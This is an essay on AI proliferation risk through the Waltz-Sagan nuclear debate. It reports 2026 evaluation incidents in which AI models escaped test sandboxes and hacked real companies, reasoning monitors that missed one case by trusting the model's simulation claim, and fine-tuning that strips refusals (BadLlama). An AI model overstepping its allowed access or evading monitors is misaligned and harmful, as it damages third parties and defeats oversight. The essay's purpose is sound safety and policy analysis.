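In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises against fictional ones. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. Nobody was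 monitoring the runs as they happened, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Other companies soon reported similar cases involving the same firm. In a statement reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model had then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Google's Heather Adkins, quoted in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), said that Gemini had got into three outside systems in May and stopped each time it identified the companies as real.

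Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the other companies' disclosures to a single test, which Anthropic had already described. An engineering team had invented a company name that happened to match a real web address. The name would have been harmless on its own, as would telling the models that they were in a simulation, but with the internet connected, the combination led models to target a real business. Perrow had this kind of unplanned interaction in mind. It also resembles Sagan's story of the bomber circling over Thule, a precaution that could have produced false evidence of a Soviet attack. Telling the models that they were offline made it easier for them to treat real systems as fake. Anthropic now wants testers to instruct a model to stay off the internet, rather than tell it that there is no connection.

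But these accidents were avoidable. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test itself, and someone could have checked the connection beforehand. Ding's explanation fits better than Perrow's, because the causes were a contractor's design and a misunderstanding between two organisations about what they had agreed. Irregular also had little time, typically 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations.

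Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. It revised that judgement in September, after finding a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. On a closer reading, it also thought the models had shown "biased reasoning" about whether their surroundings were real and "recklessness" in pursuing the task. In Sagan's terms, this moves the cases from accident towards unauthorised use, like that of the officers at Malmstrom who rigged their own missiles. With nuclear weapons, only people can act without authorisation, because the weapons don't make decisions.

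Some of the new safeguards had the same weakness. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run, and they missed the most worrying of the incidents because they relied on the model's claim that it was in a simulation. This failure illustrates why Sagan doubted that adding backups would make a system safe. However, Anthropic's monitors for blocking actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour.

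Governments can make similar mistakes. OpenAI (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, deliberately gave models internet access for a test in late July without telling them how they could use it. The institute found 19 events in which models acted outside the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It noticed after three days and then contained the activity within about an hour. The institute doesn't sell AI models, so commercial competition can't fully explain such mistakes.

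The cases support Sagan's claim that capable organisations overlook simple dangers, though none of the companies mentions him in explaining what went wrong. They don't show that a catastrophe is likely, because the break-ins did limited damage and the models were running without the safeguards that companies put on their public products. The reports are also a poor basis for ranking the companies, since a developer that never searched its records would have nothing to disclose.

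The chance of an incident also rises with the number of test runs. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a company that ran 10,000 simulations would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one incident.

### Who gives the order?

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A company head can release a model that may harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, through users who misuse it. Some other nuclear countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to order a first strike. Gibbons does not draw on Sagan in this comparison. She also thinks analysts have paid too little attention to how nuclear safety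 compares with AI safety.

Her comparison is fair for releases, but it overstates how tightly AI companies are controlled. Nuclear command is also supposed to stop anyone below the president from launching. No chief executive decided to break into anyone's systems in 2026, and requiring a second person to approve releases wouldn't have helped, because most of the damage happened before release and on a contractor's computers. A count of the organisations that hold advanced AI therefore leaves out some that can have an accident with it.

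### What more holders would add

A serious accident becomes more likely as the number of holders grows, unless each holder becomes safer. If each of n holders has an independent chance p of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^(nT). With p at 0.5 per cent and T at 20 years, that chance is about 26 per cent for three holders and 63 per cent for ten. For ten holders to be as safe as three, each would have to cut its annual risk to about 0.15 per cent. Nobody knows the value of p, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small risks add up.

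The holders' accidents wouldn't all be independent, however. Suppose half of each holder's risk comes from causes that affect them all at once, such as a hidden flaw in a widely used tool. The 20-year figure for ten holders then falls from 63 to about 42 per cent, but some of those accidents would hit all ten together. The 2026 tests are a small example. Someone who counted the four companies' cases as four independent accidents would overestimate how often companies fail, and might miss how far one contractor's mistake can spread.

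Learning would help more. If each holder's annual risk starts at 0.5 per cent and falls by a tenth every year, the chance of at least one serious accident among ten holders over 20 years is about 36 per cent. Competition could easily undo this. If having ten holders makes each of them hurry and doubles the annual risk to 1 per cent, the chance rises to 87 per cent. Waltz could reply that the formula does not account for how bad the accidents are, and that new holders are likely to be careful. But they would have to be much more careful to make up for their number.

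### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

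If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. Teams choose less safety when there are more of them because unsafe work harms a team only if it wins, and each team then wins less often. They also choose less safety when enmity is greater, and more when skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

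The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 4 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 60% | 82% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% | 82% |

More information reduces safety in this example. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is few in a close race. This complicates Sarah Kreps's proposal that rivals should be able to observe each other's progress. Openness might calm a government considering an attack, but it might also make the leading developer cut more corners.

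More teams don't always increase the danger. If μ is 1, enmity is only 0.1 and each team knows its own capability, going from two teams to three lowers the risk slightly, from about 39 to 37.5 per cent. The best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two, and when enmity is low enough that teams don't much mind losing, the leading team uses some of that advantage to be safer.

The model doesn't depend on Sagan's theory of organisations. Its teams calculate perfectly, as critics say Waltz assumes states do, and they still cause disasters. Waltz relied on rulers who fear catastrophe more than they want victory, but in the model a team that is likely to lose anyway has less reason to fear catastrophe. However, the model assumes one race with one winner, in which safety only slows a team down. If customers prefer safer AI, a careful team might also be faster.

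### Why holders might be careful anyway

Mark Zuckerberg has made an argument much like Waltz's claim that states will look after their nuclear weapons because it is in their interest, though he doesn't cite Waltz. In a post on X in mid-September, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that people won't use AI agents that disobey them, so any laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind. He added that laboratories face significant liability if their models cause harm. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking competitors to do the same.

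Customers have a strong reason to avoid an agent that deletes their files. They have less reason to care about what it does to strangers, and the organisations that models broke into in 2026 weren't the ones choosing which model to buy. Customers also can't reward precautions they can't see. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported a serious flaw that users would have had trouble judging. Liability requires somebody to notice the harm and trace it to a company, which the victims Anthropic contacted hadn't done. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the largest accidents.

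High-reliability theory offers the optimists better support. Ding notes that the US Navy's nuclear carriers and submarines have excellent safety records, and researchers attribute such records to deference to experienced operators and a habit of learning from failure. AI companies show some of this behaviour. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which led to the discovery of the other cases. More holders could therefore mean more people looking for a common fault, if they tell each other what they find. However, holders may be slow to tell the public. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Irregular had notified the relevant laboratories in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only in September, after a newspaper had reported them.

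Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, added a monitor that can stop a run immediately, and set stricter rules for the firms that do its testing. It also gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, wide access to its records and staff. When Anthropic recreated part of the worst incident in a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is better but still high. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, before it knew of the break-ins, and it admits that outside evaluations were the main thing this work missed. Sagan would have expected the company to protect its own systems first.

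Companies have also held back their own work. Meta delayed Muse, and after the break-ins Anthropic paused the riskier training environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. These decisions are evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition, though Anthropic's pause was only partial, and most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

More holders would make such restraint harder to maintain. A company that pauses gives its competitors time to catch up, and a larger field is more likely to include one that doesn't care about safety. If each holder had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping to a shared pause, the chance that all of them would do so would be 73 per cent with three holders and 35 per cent with ten. Zuckerberg thinks laboratories can simply choose to be careful, as he says Meta did. Anthropic makes such choices too, but it also wants governments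 and companies to agree on an externally verifiable way to slow the whole field. Its approach would be safer if enough holders joined, though each new holder would be one more to persuade and inspect.

Waltz counted on nuclear weapons spreading slowly enough to give new holders time to learn. The first known case of an Anthropic model breaking into a real system during the company's tests happened in January 2026, but the company didn't start looking for such cases until July. By then, four of its models had broken into real systems.

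## What changes when the capability can be copied?

A country that builds nuclear weapons can later take them apart, as South Africa did with all six of its bombs around 1990. By contrast, a company that publishes a model's weights can remove the file from its own website but can't find and delete the copies other people have made, and every copy works as well as the original.

An open model also lacks most of the safeguards that a company can apply to a model it runs itself, such as filtering requests, watching for misuse and closing accounts. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train it to comply. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues did so with a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

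The best open models are now some months behind the best closed ones, so keeping a model closed delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it. People who don't want to wait for a published model may eventually be able to train their own. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in 2031.

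### Holders nobody can deter

Waltz assumed that nuclear weapons would spread slowly, to a few governments with something to lose. Thousands of people can download a popular open model in a day, and nobody knows who most of them are.

Deterrence works only if the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity exceeds the attacker's gain. For someone who misuses a downloaded model, the chance of punishment is the chance that investigators identify and catch him, and the most he can lose is his own freedom or life. If he expects to die in the attack anyway, punishment would take almost nothing from him, so better detective work won't deter him.

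Deterrence is more likely to fail when more people have the capability. Suppose ten million people can run a dangerous model, and one in a million of them would use it to kill as many people as possible. Even if threats deter everyone else, someone has to stop those ten people another way. Waltz doubted that nuclear weapons would be much use to terrorists, but that is less reassuring for AI, because people can also use the same model to write software, commit fraud and answer questions about biology.

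Sagan's argument holds up better, but it also misses part of the problem. He studied organisations with commanders, routines and guards, and his remedies, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, need someone in charge. A person who uses a downloaded model to help start an epidemic has no bureaucracy that could fail, and the harm is deliberate rather than accidental. Sagan's theory still applies to the company that published the weights, because it judged the model safe to release while under competitive pressure. If that judgement was wrong, the company can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

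However, anyone who copies a large open model still has to buy or rent several expensive chips to run it. A company with 100,000 suitable chips can run ten thousand times as many copies as someone with ten. Open weights therefore spread the quality of AI more evenly than the quantity. This favours governments and large companies in work that takes a lot of computing, such as searching a whole country's software for flaws. Having more chips is much less of an advantage where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

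### Wide access without deterrence

Some people accept that AI will spread widely but do not expect its holders to deter one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the view behind this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools, and reject treating it as a separate and possibly superintelligent species.

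In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond aligning models and restricting who has them. They say the most neglected of these defences is resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. It could include keeping software up to date, checking orders for synthetic DNA, and preparing hospitals for an epidemic.

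Their argument doesn't rely on Waltz or Sagan and is hard to assign to either. They accept the spread of a powerful technology, as Waltz did, but don't expect fear of retaliation to make it safe. Like Sagan, they expect trouble, but they put less hope in limiting the number of holders.

The case for resilience is strongest where a defence works against every attacker. A repaired software flaw stays repaired no matter who has the model, whereas a restriction can fail as soon as one holder leaks or publishes it. Wide access also lets a small hospital or a volunteer programmer use the same tools as attackers. But a model can spread in a day, and defences take time to build, so people may be harmed before the defences are ready. A temporary restriction could therefore help resilience by giving defenders more time to prepare.

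### Software flaws in 2026

Software security offers an early test, because AI has made flaws much easier to find. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches with AI. Anthropic runs a large programme called Glasswing that uses its models to find flaws, but VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's total, about half a per cent. Many other researchers and companies found the rest, often with AI tools. This supports the claim that defenders gain from wide access, but many of these defenders probably used models that companies run for their customers. The figures are therefore better evidence for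 letting many people use AI than for publishing weights.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4 per cent, according to VulnCheck figures cited by Cornelißen. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a similar figure in July for flaws that AI had found, and quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was so far helping research more than attacks.

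But if the total doubles and the share exploited stays the same, twice as many flaws are exploited. At 1.4 per cent, the number would rise from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The final figure could be higher, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws published this autumn. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. None of these counts measures the damage, which depends on what the attackers broke into.

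Fixing the flaws has been harder than finding them. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had scanned more than a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By May 2026, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 97, or at most 9 per cent. A low figure was to be expected, because the scan was only a few months old and maintainers normally get about 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

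It is hard to tell how far maintainers have caught up since. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's ledger of flaws after five months and called AI tools incredibly valuable for finding them, but complained that the published data contained many discrepancies and still covered only a small fraction of the findings.

Large companies are coping better than volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had included more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Volunteers don't have the staff to do this, but they can start with the flaws that matter most. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends choosing them by signs of real attacks and the damage a failure would do, as well as by severity. Even then, a patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing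 it can show attackers how to find the flaw on unpatched machines.

The figures support a modest version of the resilience argument. Defenders have found many flaws, and there has been no collapse. But in May, at least, AI was finding open-source flaws much faster than defenders were fixing them, and software is one of the easier things to repair.

### Other differences from the bomb

Copying is only one way AI differs from nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars often borrow the vocabulary of deterrence without assuming that the technologies are alike. They also use nuclear failures as warnings, including the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve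 American dominance. Hatz argues that differences can be informative too, because they can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. She doesn't discuss the Waltz–Sagan debate, but most of the differences she lists are relevant to it.

AI is a general-purpose technology, which is the main reason scholars give for not calling the whole competition an arms race. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, contrast it with nuclear technology, which matters in world politics mainly as a weapon and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI's generality weakens Waltz's argument, because states use AI every day, including for small attacks that nobody would answer with a war. It also makes it harder to act on Sagan's pessimism by keeping the number of holders small, because countries without AI could miss out on a lot of medical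 and economic progress, whereas most lose little by not having the bomb.

Private companies build the leading models, which is a problem mainly for Waltz. He expected rulers to be careful because a nuclear war could destroy their country and end their rule. The worst that can happen to a company is bankruptcy, and its managers can find other jobs. Sagan's account of organisations fits companies well, but they have no ready equivalent of the civilian control he wants over armed forces. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), a podcast by two nuclear policy experts, argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

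AI also has no clear threshold. Horowitz and Kahn point out that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A country that acquires its first capable model therefore doesn't get the sudden protection that Waltz expected from a first bomb. Sagan's worry about preventive attack also weakens if no single step makes a rival much more dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would revive that worry, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

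### Verifying who has what

Rivals have trouble verifying how advanced each other's AI is, which is another problem for Waltz's argument. An attacker facing the mix of real and dummy warheads Waltz described would know that some were real, but a government may not know whether its rival has a dangerous AI capability at all. This uncertainty makes the misjudgements Sagan feared more likely, but it also makes an agreement to limit the number of holders harder to enforce.

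Nuclear inspectors had similar difficulties. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the test ban talks of early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections a year each would allow on its territory. They never settled the dispute, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. AI training is more like an underground test than an atmospheric one, but it produces no seismic waves to detect.

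*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that people who write about AI tend to mix up. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country isn't diverting material from its civilian programme to weapons. Arms control inspections let rivals check each other's compliance with agreed limits. An AI agreement might need both, to establish what a data centre is being used for and whether each country is keeping its promises. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political and expect the same for AI, where better sensors won't help much if governments don't let anyone install them.

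### Systems that speed up research or disobey

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI can help develop its own successors. This threatens Waltz's condition that new holders have time to learn. Suppose a country is six months behind, and the leader's AI then triples the speed of its research. If the follower takes six months to get the same help, the leader will by then have done work that would previously have taken eighteen months. A balance that looked stable could disappear before either government had adjusted to it. The organisations Sagan describes would also have less time to learn from their mistakes, although AI might help them find those mistakes sooner.

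Researchers disagree about how close this is. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously but see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved quickly, and open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which is sensible because such results quickly go out of date.

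A misaligned system that acts against its own holder is a problem for both sides of the debate. Waltz relies on the threat of retaliation, but that threat is aimed at the holder, who may not have ordered the attack and may be one of its victims. The threat could still persuade holders to be careful before they use a system, but only if they can tell whether it is safe. Sagan worried about unauthorised use by officers, whom a court martial could punish. Nobody knows how to threaten a misaligned AI in the same way, and if it has copied itself to other people's computers, there may be no obvious target for retaliation.

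### Chips and uranium

Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear controls work because countries need plutonium or enriched uranium, and a group of suppliers can refuse to provide them. They think AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of chips to China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to make their own, and better methods reduce the number of chips that developers need. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can slow the technology's spread but can't stop it. They prefer standards like those for medicines and aviation, enforced through existing institutions where possible.

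Uranium ore is fairly common. The hard part is enriching it, which, like making chips, takes specialised equipment that few suppliers sell. Nuclear controls had gaps too. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, but the controls still slowed the spread of the bomb. If chip controls do the same for AI, they will help to meet Waltz's condition of gradual spread.

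Several of the works in Hatz's review take this view. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. Baker thinks AI agreements might be about as verifiable as nuclear ones if inspectors focused on hardware and prepared their methods early. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that would allow limited proliferation of advanced AI, with rules for its use and a share of the benefits for other countries. Their proposal is the closest of these to the measured spread that Waltz wanted.

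Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than nuclear material, and nothing in nuclear technology corresponds to publishing trained weights. Chip controls may stop a country from training a leading model, but they can't stop it from downloading a published one, though they can still limit how many copies the country runs.

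The amount inspectors have to look for also changes. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and it can use much the same figure for decades. For language models, Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, a developer would need about a 140th as much after five years. To cover systems with the same ability by then, a limit that applies only to the largest data centres today would have to include far smaller ones, most of them doing ordinary work.
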